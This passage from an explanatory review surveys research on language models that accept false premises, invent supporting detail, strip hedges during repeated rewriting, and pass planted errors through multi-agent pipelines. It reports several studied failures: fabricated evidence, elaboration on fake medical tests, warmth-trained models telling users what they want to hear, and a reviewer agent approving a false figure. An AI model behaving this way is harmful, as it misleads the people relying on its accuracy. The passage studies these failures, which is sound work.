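This fits accommodation, but the model can also infer from stronger wording what the user wants to hear. At the top two levels, the user asks outright for a supporting text, so a model that writes one is following an instruction. A Writer in a pipeline is similarly instructed to turn the Analyst's findings into prose and not to dispute them. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) also offers a conversational explanation of why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.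 This explanation and the one based on training could both be right, since training could strengthen a habit that models first picked up from human text.

### Rewards for giving an answer

Developers train models further on tests and on people's preferences between answers. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is never worse. If a test deducted c points for a wrong answer, guessing would score higher on average than abstaining only when p was greater than c / (1 + c), which is 50 percent for a penalty of one point and 75 percent for a penalty of three.

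*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, argues against this kind of scoring. The argument applies a little differently to false premises, because the right response is to object rather than abstain. But a test whose questions all have true premises never rewards objecting either, so practising on thousands of such questions does not teach a model that a question can be wrong.

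Agreeableness is a related problem. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025) tested how models respond to illogical medical requests. According to Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the models overwhelmingly failed to challenge these requests even though they had the information to do so. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain their compliance, at least in those cases, but the result doesn't show that training caused it.

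To show that training leads a model to add detail to a false premise, researchers have to change the training. Nature's *Friendlier LLMs tell users what they want to hear* describes research that did so and found that a model trained to respond warmly was more likely to give incorrect information and reinforce conspiracy beliefs. The training explanation is therefore better supported than most, though the finding is more about false answers in general than invented detail.

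### Building on an earlier mistake

A model's own words become part of its input, so if it begins an answer with a mistake, it may treat the mistake as another premise. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this "snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer first and then justified it with another false claim, such as factors that don't multiply to the number. When the researchers asked about those false claims separately, with no earlier answer depending on them, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent.

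The models in that experiment are long out of date, and a model that reasons before it answers doesn't have to commit to an answer in its first word. But it can still build on a mistake in its reasoning. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported false claims. In 57 percent of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, and in 82 percent of those, it made small errors while gathering supporting evidence, then carried them through to a confident conclusion. In 43 percent of the 240 responses, the model selected or misrepresented facts. In around 12 percent, it made up evidence, almost always when it was prompted to write an article.

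The last figure is a rare direct count of invented support, but it is a share of failures, not of all answers. It also doesn't show whether the early errors caused the later ones, because an answer heading for the wrong conclusion would probably contain errors throughout.

Madiraju tested cause and effect more directly by altering a model's written-out calculation, either removing a quantity from the middle or replacing it with a wrong one. Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, then had to finish the calculation.

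| Place of the change | Correct answers, value deleted | Correct answers, value corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.6% | 18.6% |
| Middle | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Late | 97.9% | 34.5% |

The model could nearly always fill a late gap from the problem itself, so it had the information it needed to catch a wrong number in the same place, but it flagged only 34 percent of the corrupted values. This result comes from a single model, but the two conditions differ only in whether the value is missing or wrong.

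It also suggests that "staying consistent with oneself" may be a misleading description, because Madiraju had inserted the wrong value and the model still calculated with it. If a model relies on any number already in the working, it doesn't matter much who put it there, so a wrong number from an earlier model in a chain could have the same effect.

### The missing price

A model can notice when a question lacks the information needed to answer it but still accept invented information. Given Madiraju's invented price for Jones's 14 items, the model calculated the total without comment. When the question said instead that Jones was born in Ohio, the same model replied that the total couldn't be determined because the problem contained no financial information.

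The total is 14 times the price, so a price of three dollars gives 42, while five would give 70. The problem doesn't support any one price over another, so the dollar value of the answer depends entirely on the number in the question. The model had enough information to do the multiplication, which Madiraju calls sufficiency. He uses validity for whether the source supports that information. The model reported the gap that the birthplace left in the calculation, but it raised no objection once the price filled that gap.

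To check that this wasn't a quirk of a few items, Madiraju varied whether the extra premise contained a usable quantity and whether it concerned a person in the problem or a stranger to it. Each of the four combinations had 150 items. When the premise concerned a person in the problem, Gemma-4-E2B flagged 85 percent of questions as unanswerable if the quantity was unusable and 55 percent if it was usable. Across the four models, a usable quantity raised the share of responses that gave an answer anyway by 9 to 37 percentage points. Flagging fell in all four models, but by less in the larger model of each family.

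A person who asks a question is entitled to stipulate a price, so it is reasonable for the model to multiply by it. This is harder to justify inside a chain, where the three-dollar price may come from a search result or another model's guess, neither of which has the same authority.

The excuse also fails when a model attributes the invented premise to its source, as one did when it attributed a made-up figure of 24 charters a year to a passage about the Normans. The next model would have to check the passage to discover that the figure isn't there. Madiraju doesn't report how often this happens, so the example shows only that a model can go from accepting a false premise to inventing support for it.

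Asserting a missing fact can make a model less likely to notice that it is missing. In the arithmetic problems, the rate at which models flagged the missing fact fell by up to 38 points when the question asserted the fact instead of asking for it. On the reading test, Gemma-4-E2B's rate fell from 95 to 53 percent, but two other models flagged almost everything in both versions, so a model can resist an asserted premise when it has a passage to check.

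Madiraju tried a simple remedy, prompting Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding, but the model did worse. Its accuracy on sound questions fell from 61 to 39 percent, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30 to 5 percent. The medical experiments suggest that other prompts may well do better.

### Made-up laboratory tests

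Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring elaboration on a large scale in their medical study, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and had physicians validate the cases. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" as examples of the fabricated details.

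Six models processed the cases under three conditions, producing 5,400 outputs. The first condition used ordinary settings, the second added a warning that the input might contain inaccuracies, and the third set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word.

Omar and colleagues report hallucination rates of 50 to 82 percent across models and prompting methods. The caution lowered the average from 66 to 44 percent. For GPT-4o, the best performer, it lowered the rate from 53 to 23 percent, which is below the stated range, so the range presumably leaves out the runs with the caution. (Such warnings are one safeguard among several.)

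They classified an output as a hallucination if the model "elaborated on the fabricated detail", but according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), they also counted any response that endorsed the detail or treated it as valid. An answer that merely recommended repeating the serum neurostatin test would count, even if it invented nothing else. The 66 percent is therefore best read as the share of outputs that accepted the false detail, and the share that elaborated on it would be lower. The researchers do say that the models often expanded on the detail and confidently explained conditions that don't exist.

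Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely next word, made no significant difference. In many cases, the resulting answer still treated the made-up test as real, so the inventions weren't mainly unlucky draws from a range of mostly sensible answers.

The effect of the caution suggests that some models were able to doubt the detail but didn't do so by default. That can't be the only cause, since the average was still 44 percent with the caution. Made-up terms may also be unusually hard to reject. A model can have learned that the ferry carried 24,000 passengers, which contradicts 40,000, but no textbook states that serum neurostatin doesn't exist. The model would have to infer that the term is probably made up because it has never seen it, even though an unfamiliar term could also be the name of a new laboratory test.

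Invented support in a long answer can also spread well beyond the original detail, but researchers have mostly not studied this. *AdversaRiskQA* (January 2026) reported that no earlier research had examined how injected misinformation affects the accuracy of a long answer as a whole.

### False advice in a hospital note

The same group published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports nine leading models and more than a million prompts. The study used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, health myths from social media, and simulated cases. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk.

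The basic prompt in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated information. Models still accepted about 32 percent of the false content overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Because the prompt alerted the models to possible errors, the study measures how often alerted models accept false content, and it provides little evidence about whether they add detail to it.

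Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives acceptance rates that differ widely by kind of text, with 46.1 percent for the discharge notes and 8.9 percent for the Reddit myths. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison between notes and Reddit posts doesn't quite establish that, because the false claims were different. The Reddit posts contained popular myths, and debunkings of those will have been in the models' training data, whereas a physician had newly invented the advice in the notes. The study's other manipulation is more convincing because it changed only the framing of the claim. Saying that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim raised acceptance, while saying that many people believed it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because phrases like "everyone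 says so" often introduce myths.

This matters for chains because models usually write in a formal and confident style. If the first model turns a Reddit rumour into a paragraph that reads like a discharge note, the second may be more likely to accept it. The experiment didn't include such a handoff, but hedge loss would also make acceptance more likely.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false statements in this study and had a hallucination rate of 53 percent in the earlier one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the materials and scoring differed. Still, a model asked to find mistakes will probably find more of them than a model asked to discuss the patient, and in most pipeline calls the model isn't asked to look for mistakes.

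### How often newer models object

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025 or earlier. Some newer models are far more likely to challenge a bad premise, but the improvement is uneven.

BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. In results published by the evaluation site Arena, the share of answers with clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 percent across 88 combinations of model and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while OpenAI's models went from 12 percent for GPT-4o to 48 percent for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, so its exact score warrants some caution, but the gap between models is too wide for that to be the main explanation.

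Extra reasoning often didn't help on this test, and it made results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that models trained to solve problems use the extra time to construct an answer instead of questioning the problem. But Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percent. The kind of question could explain the difference. A model that thinks longer about a false health claim may recall evidence against it, but it has no such evidence to recall for a nonsensical question.

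A model could presumably score well by objecting to everything, so its response to sound questions matters too. In *RPCBench* (2026), which plants flawed premises in requests for recommendations, 11 models detected about half of the flaws on their own and raised false alarms on only 0.55 percent of the clean requests. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on people's own devices made up answers to 69 percent of 110 false-premise questions but wrongly refused only 0.7 percent of 150 ordinary ones. Similar small models made up answers less often, about 26 percent of the time for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. The low rates of false alarms and wrongful refusals suggest that these models have room to object more often.

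The most recent evidence is from engineering. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested 14 models in late September and early October 2026. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound problem and a version made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the initial prompt gave no hint that a problem might be flawed.

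Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics doesn't explain the difference. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate sound problems and GPT-5.5 solved only 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible ones. The ranking also differs from BullshitBench, where Anthropic's models led. Whether a model challenges a premise seems to depend a good deal on the subject and the kind of flaw.

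One pair concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push up but can't pull down. The mechanics imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 millimetres, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 millimetres downward. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and rejected the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the gauge reading. Sonnet 5 considered whether the end had lifted, then decided that the false reading "directly confirms" that it hadn't.

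Claude Fable 5.1 instead pointed out that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored the reading, gave the correct solution for a beam that lifts, and marked the problem "solved". Stronger models usually did this when they failed to reject an impossible problem. Together, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. They described the flaw in all 12 replies and answered a corrected problem in 11.

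Yang and Wang later retested four models with a different form. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, but did not tell the models to look for a defect.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original form | Impossible problems rejected, new form | Sound problems solved, original form | Sound problems solved, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
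| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Giving the models a place to report a flaw brought out nearly all of the objections, although three of the models then solved fewer sound problems. Opus 5's results also show the risk of relying on a single run. It rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in earlier runs with the original form, but only 12 in this one. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers normally vary that much.

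Fable 5.1's full reply identifies the gauge reading as wrong, but its status marks the problem as solved, so a program that reads only the status would miss the error. In 5 of the 11 replies that answered a corrected problem, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a handoff that passes on only the structured answer would lose it.

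## What repeated rewriting by models removes and invents

When language models repeatedly rewrite a text, they drop much of its detail and give it a tone and length of their own. Sometimes they also add facts. Researchers have measured the loss and the change in tone quite well, but most of the evidence for added facts comes from individual texts.

### Drift towards a common form

The method goes back to 2023, when Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran chains like Bartlett's with language models in place of people. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that those models had human-like biases, such as favouring negative, threatening or social information. A false warning may therefore survive rewriting better than a dull correction.

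Perez and colleagues then tested how the instruction affects a chain. They gave 20 human-written texts to six models, all now old, and ran chains of 50 calls. Each chain repeated one of three instructions, which told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, which are values that chains approach from many different starting points. For each combination of property, model and instruction, they fitted a straight line:

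value after 50 calls = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the whole chain brings the value ever closer to I / (1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. At a strength of 1, every text ends at the same value wherever it started.

Suppose I is 60 words and s is 0.4, which puts the attractor at 100 words. After 50 calls, a 200-word text has shrunk to 140 words and a 50-word text has grown to 80. The models can shorten the first text by deleting things, but they have to supply 30 extra words for the second.

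The pull was strongest when the models had to continue a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. When the researchers varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed, more freedom also made the pull stronger. Its direction depended on the model, with chains of GPT-3.5 making texts shorter on average and chains of GPT-4o-mini making them longer.

None of the four properties concerns truth, so a text could keep its tone and length while every fact in it changed. These experiments show that models pull texts towards common forms, but they do not show what happens to the claims in those texts.

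### What survives 100 calls

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked claims in 100 separate chains that all started from their library article. Nearly all the lost details disappeared within the first 20 calls, and the number of surviving details then held steady. The text shrank to about 50 words, roughly a quarter of its original length.

The town's name survived in every chain, the cost of the project in most, the mention of the City Council in half, and the 6–3 vote in 30 percent. Hedges disappeared much faster, with half gone after a single call. Half of the quotations and percentages were gone within three calls.

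Arguments in the same text also compete for space. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote texts about housing or controversial campus speakers, each with four arguments, two of them of a kind that people usually find persuasive. After 100 calls, the persuasive arguments had kept 25 percent of their key terms and the others 14 percent. When each argument went through a chain alone, the difference was small for housing and slightly reversed for campus speakers. Persuasive arguments aren't necessarily accurate, so rewriting could remove a correction that takes some explaining and keep a false claim that needs no explanation.

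### Whether tentative claims become more certain

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. They sent each version through 100 chains and scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10.

The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 calls, the averages for all ten versions were around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. The hedged versions had risen by up to 1.8 points and the confident ones had fallen by up to 2.6. The gap between the more hedged half and the more confident half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which would be an attractor strength of roughly 0.9 on Perez and colleagues' measure.

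Tentative claims therefore became more certain, and confident claims lost more certainty than the tentative ones gained. Readers of the final texts could no longer tell from the tone whether a claim was a rumour its author doubted or a fact its author had checked.

Belem and colleagues found a different imbalance in single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Four of their five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the most hedged scientific sentences, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most confident ones. Both studies found that tentative claims usually become firmer. They disagree about confident claims, perhaps because the sweetener texts used phrases like "irrefutable fact", which can be softened considerably, while few scientific papers use wording that strong.

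The exact percentages call for some caution because Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge which of two sentences sounded more certain, and people who made the same comparisons often disagreed with each other. The model did, however, match the average human judgement better than a typical individual did. There were also exceptions to the general pattern, such as Llama 3.3, which lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

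In chains of five paraphrases, nearly all of the change in scientific sentences came at the first call, while certainty in radiology sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20 percent of radiology sentences after one call and in 40 percent after five. If each call had a 20 percent chance of permanently raising a sentence's certainty, the share after five calls would be 67 percent, so later calls added less than the first. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, which may have left later calls more to remove.

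In human chains, people tend to pull a message towards what they already believe. Belem and colleagues tested whether models do the same by asking them for their own views on the scientific claims. A model's agreement with a claim had no meaningful correlation with how it changed the claim's certainty. Models therefore seem to drop hedges less because of their beliefs than for other reasons, perhaps habits of style. If so, a model could remove the hedge from a claim that it would reject if asked directly.

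### Facts that nobody supplied

Ghafouri and Ferrara printed seven of their chains' final texts, and at least three contain facts that aren't in the originals. Each of the seven had been through 100 calls, plus one more to prepare it for human readers. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that their chains compress texts without substituting new material, because the library article became much shorter while staying on topic. But a text can get shorter and still gain a few new claims.

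In the library article, a councilman who opposed the project warned of cost overruns and pointed to an earlier parks project that had gone 40 percent over budget. The final text omits him and the parks project, and warns of "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" for the library itself. Like the razor in Allport and Postman's subway picture, the figure survived but its meaning changed, in this case from an opponent's comparison to a forecast.

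The final text also dates the project from January 2024 to September 2026. The original gave January as the start of construction but no year, and described the investment as lasting two years. A model probably added 2024 to complete the date.

One of the hedged sweetener texts mentioned only "scattered observations" and said that people's preferences might shift elsewhere. Its final version begins with "Recent research suggests" and says that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. That explanation may be true, and a model could have learned it in training, but the rewriting added both the explanation and the reference to recent research.

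The third example, a post by someone moving to Seattle for a new job, grew from 37 words to 60. The final version changes 15 March from the person's last day at the old job to their first day at the new one. It also invents a housing search, saying that they want to live in one of three named areas and insist on being near the light rail. Perhaps a model in the chain treated the post as a request for help with the move, and later calls reported its suggestions as the person's wishes. The growth is consistent with an attractor for length, though a single text is weak evidence.

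The invention in a fourth text is less obvious. The original described four views on whether universities should host controversial speakers, but in the final version, universities manage such speakers "using a four-pillar framework", which a reader could easily mistake for an existing policy.

Ghafouri and Ferrara measured this kind of change more systematically in a text that presented three views on data privacy. After 100 model calls, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and words such as "framework" and "pillars" had become 74 percent more frequent. The original had no numbered lists or bullet points, but the final texts averaged 1.13.

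Seven texts are too few to show how often models invent facts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* offers broader evidence, although the models it tested are small and old. In it, Mohamed and colleagues had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In their best-known example, Llama-3.1-8B translated a sentence from a news story back and forth between English and Thai.

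| Round | What happened | What the 50,000 was |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A lorry's load of slabs fell and wrote off a car, and the driver got a fine | The car's value in pounds |
| 2 | One slab fell and damaged a car, and the driver got a fine | The most the car could be worth, in pounds |
| 10 | A large rock came off a bus, and the bus got a fine | The fine in dollars |
| 50 | A large rock struck a bus, and there was an explosion | Compensation for the bus, in dollars |
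| 100 | A large rock hit a small car, and there was an explosion | Compensation for the car, in dollars |

The number remained through all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine, and then to compensation. Some of these changes may have repaired earlier mistakes. If a rock has hit a bus, compensation makes more sense than a fine. The explosion appeared by round 50 and remained at round 100, so later calls treated it like any other part of the story.

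Mohamed and colleagues scored models' versions of 150 documents from each of three collections by how many of their claims the originals supported. Omitting a claim doesn't add an unsupported one, so a falling score points to distortion or invention, though it can't distinguish them. The scores of news articles fell only slightly in translation through French. Through Thai, they fell about 4.5 times as steeply with Llama and more than five times as steeply with Mistral. Combining the two models didn't reliably help. Mixed chains did slightly worse than either model alone in French, and in Thai they did better than Mistral but worse than Llama.

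Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, come closer to measuring invention. They built 700 five-step chains made up of people, models or both. They introduced measures of lost meaning and factual uncertainty, and an index of how hallucinations accumulate along a chain. Their main finding about mixed chains is that a model refining a human summary tends to preserve meaning well. This suggests that a model can improve on a person's summary, but a text can preserve the original's meaning and still contain an added cause or date.

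### How much the instruction matters

The models that shortened the library article had instructions to share its important parts. A different instruction can give a very different result.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models short work briefs containing 12 facts and told every model in the chain to pass on the complete brief. DeepSeek-v4-flash preserved at least 97 percent of the facts over six handoffs, whichever of five message formats it used. It preserved every fact when it wrote in ordinary prose and was also told to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preserved only 61 to 82 percent.

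After the third handoff in the small model's chains, Zeng also replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a wrong one. The wrong name survived three more handoffs in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in matching chains without the error, so the models copied what they received whether it was true or false.

The planted error did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts. That is evidence against the idea that one mistake quickly corrupts everything around it, though no other fact in the brief depended on the name. The test also wouldn't have detected elaboration, because Zeng checked the answers to 12 fixed questions, and a new sentence explaining why the wrong person was in charge wouldn't have changed any of them.

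*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes a similar dependence on instructions and uses it to criticise simulations of human behaviour. Liu and colleagues had previously told agents to pass rumours on "as accurately as possible" along chains of 15, and found that the messages remained quite accurate. In a replication without that instruction, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

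They also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and found no statistically significant difference between these chains and those without an accuracy instruction. The result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.079), so it doesn't show that the two kinds of chain are equally inaccurate, but it does undermine the claim that these agents transmit information accurately without being told to.

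The objection applies to studies that use models to learn about people. In a working chain, the instruction is part of the design, and the designer should ask for accuracy if it helps. No neutral instruction would show how models "naturally" rewrite. Asking for the important parts of the library article also steers the models, because it encourages them to leave things out.

A single different instruction near the end of a chain can change a text's tone more than the 100 calls before it. In one of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, a post by someone terrified about changing jobs still read as mainly anxious in 96 percent of chains after 100 calls. They then asked the model to share the text with a human reader. After that one call, 27 percent of the texts were still mainly anxious, and 55 percent had become mainly hopeful.

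Instructions make models less likely to change how certain a claim sounds, but they don't prevent it. When Belem and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rewrite scientific findings in the style of a newspaper, it changed the level of certainty in 75 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for an ordinary paraphrase. Telling models to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the level of certainty lowered the average rate of such changes in news rewriting from 64 to 42 percent across models. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, so the instructions removed most of the bias towards greater certainty but left many individual errors.

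Mohamed and colleagues report that controlling the temperature setting can reduce distortion in repeated translation. But when Belem and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the models changed a text's certainty more often, mostly by raising it.

The premise that rewriting removes warning signs therefore holds fairly well when models summarise freely, especially for attributions and heavily hedged claims. But this loss isn't inevitable when text passes between models. In Zeng's chains, a capable model copied names, numbers and rules almost perfectly, though the briefs didn't test whether it also preserves doubt.

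### Why a text can look better supported when nothing was added

For each kind of content, Ghafouri and Ferrara showed original and relayed texts to around 200 people. They asked about credibility only for the sweetener texts, using one heavily hedged version and one very confident version.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Confident, original | Confident, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
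| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Would share | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

The relayed version of the hedged text is the one with the invented research, so its higher ratings could come from the lost hedges, the added source or both. The confident text is easier to interpret. Its relayed version is a single sentence about people using artificial sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight. Readers trusted it considerably more than the original even though it contains no evidence and no new claim, so removing words was enough to raise trust.

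However, both originals were deliberately extreme. One called it "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and almost any competent editor would have made that more credible. Readers also saw only one relayed version of each text, so they might have rated versions from other chains differently.

Relayed texts did worse on some measures. People who read the relayed library article felt less well informed than those who read the original, and they answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent. Only 1 percent correctly identified the councilman who had called the timeline unrealistic. The printed question offered three names and no "not stated" option, so most people presumably chose the mayor, the only one of the three still mentioned in the relayed text. Readers also found the relayed texts about privacy and campus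 speakers less balanced. They can evidently notice that something is missing, at least when the text is about a project or a debate.

A missing hedge is harder to notice. A reader who sees that "one local newsletter suggests" the Eastmere ferry "may have carried 40,000" passengers can give the figure little weight. Suppose this reader has found that hedged claims from newsletters are right 50 percent of the time and plain statements in reports are right 90 percent of the time. If a model rewrites the sentence as "The ferry carried 40,000 passengers", the reader's confidence in the figure should rise from 50 to 90 percent, although the rewrite adds no evidence. The reader also can't check the newsletter, because the text no longer mentions it.

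## When pipelines build on an error and when they correct it

The fourth premise of the argument is that the next model in a chain treats a false claim as established. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. Singh and Pawar planted false figures in a financial pipeline and found that the figures became harder to catch as the text passed through it. Jamshidi and colleagues had models revise one another's answers and found that the error score fell. Both could be right, since an agent that can't see a company's filings is in a worse position to catch errors than one revising an account of photosynthesis. But both studies have measurement problems that make their main results look clearer than they are.

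### How a false cost figure gets approved

In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the Analyst computes a rise of 8.3 percent from the false figure of 71.2 billion dollars, and the Writer adds supply chain disruptions as the cause. The Reviewer then approves the text as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". This verdict is fair because the Reviewer was only instructed to check the text for internal consistency, and the figure, the rise and the cause fit together well. The Reviewer's input didn't include the correct figure of 63.1 billion dollars.

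The example doesn't give the previous year's costs, but a rise of 8.3 percent to 71.2 billion implies they were about 65.7 billion. On those numbers, the correct figure would mean costs fell by 4 percent, so the Writer has explained a rise that didn't happen.

The example is probably an illustration rather than an actual run. The false figure is only 12.8 percent above the correct one, while the experiment changed dollar amounts by at least 15 percent. Singh and Pawar also tracked only the planted figures, not the causes the Writer attached to them, so their study doesn't show how often the Writer invented an explanation for a false figure.

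They describe four states an error passes through. It starts as a raw fact, which a reader can look up in the filing. It then becomes a derived figure, which a reader has to trace back to the numbers behind it. Next it becomes part of a narrative, such as "significant cost headwinds", which may contain no number. It reaches the fourth state, which they call invisible, once the Reviewer has approved the text.

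### Harder to find, or no longer there

Singh and Pawar measured how hard errors are to detect by checking each agent's output in two ways. GPT-4o read the text without any source and flagged suspicious claims, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o caught | Errors the program caught | Errors at least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
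| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop came at the Analyst, and the Reviewer made little difference. In the final text, both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors, which Singh and Pawar describe as surviving undetected.

But a check can also miss an error because the text no longer contains it. If the Writer leaves the cost figure out of its few hundred words, a check of that text can't detect the error. Detection rates therefore fall both because some errors become harder to recognise and because others disappear.

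Another of their experiments suggests that many did disappear. It used the same planted errors but ran the pipeline on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o mini, and searched each text for the false figures themselves. With no checks in the pipeline, 92.2 percent of the false figures were in the Analyst's text, 65.9 percent in the Writer's and 60.7 percent in the Reviewer's. About 39 percent of the errors were therefore missing from the final reports, although no agent after the Researcher had been able to look at the filings. (The search couldn't find 3.2 percent of them even at the start, because of mismatched units.)

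The survival rate of 60.7 percent may understate the damage, because a report can omit the false figure and still rely on it. For example, a report that says costs rose by 8.3 percent without mentioning 71.2 billion would pass the search, even though its claim depends on that figure.

Singh and Pawar also report a "correction rate" of 26.6 percent without any checks, which is surprising because the later agents had no access to the filings. They don't explain this result. Perhaps the Researcher's text sometimes gave the same figure twice and only one copy was altered. Gemini may also have reproduced some figures from its training data.

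Without a source, a model can mostly judge only whether a figure is plausible. When Singh and Pawar asked four other models to find the errors in the Researcher's text, where the figures were still in their original form, the models caught between 51 and 87 percent. Altered percentages were the easiest to catch, at 71 to 98 percent, compared with 49 to 86 percent for dollar amounts. Few readers would find $71.2 billion less believable than $63.1 billion for a company of Boeing's size. Singh and Pawar don't report how many correct figures the models flagged, which matters because a model that flagged every figure would have caught all the errors.

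### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then put a program at each of the three handoffs to compare the numbers with reference values and pass corrections to the next agent. With these checks, 16.2 percent of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 60.7 percent without them. The number of reports free of planted errors rose from 26 to 96 out of 140. When the same program checked only the final report, 58.4 percent of the errors remained.

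They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it detected. The 58.4 percent is therefore close to what a second run without checks would give. A fairer test would have sent the report back for revision. The experiment does show that a pipeline can remove most errors if a check has access to the right figures and a later agent receives the corrections.

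Even then, the agents didn't always use what they received. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, a later agent dropped the false figure without replacing it with the right one. The first check flagged 75.4 percent of the false figures, but the Analyst's later text still contained 70.2 percent of all the false figures, so at least 45 percent were flagged and reappeared anyway.

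The Analyst may have repeated some of the numbers to correct them, and a search for numbers wouldn't recognise that. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar problem in a travel-planning experiment, where the judge treated an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination.

Singh and Pawar summarise the process as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each step depends only on the current state. The three checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of errors, so they give the chances of escaping them as 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent. Multiplying these gives the predicted survival rate:

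0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The prediction is 10.6 percent, while the measured rate was 16.2 percent. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and reformatted numbers.

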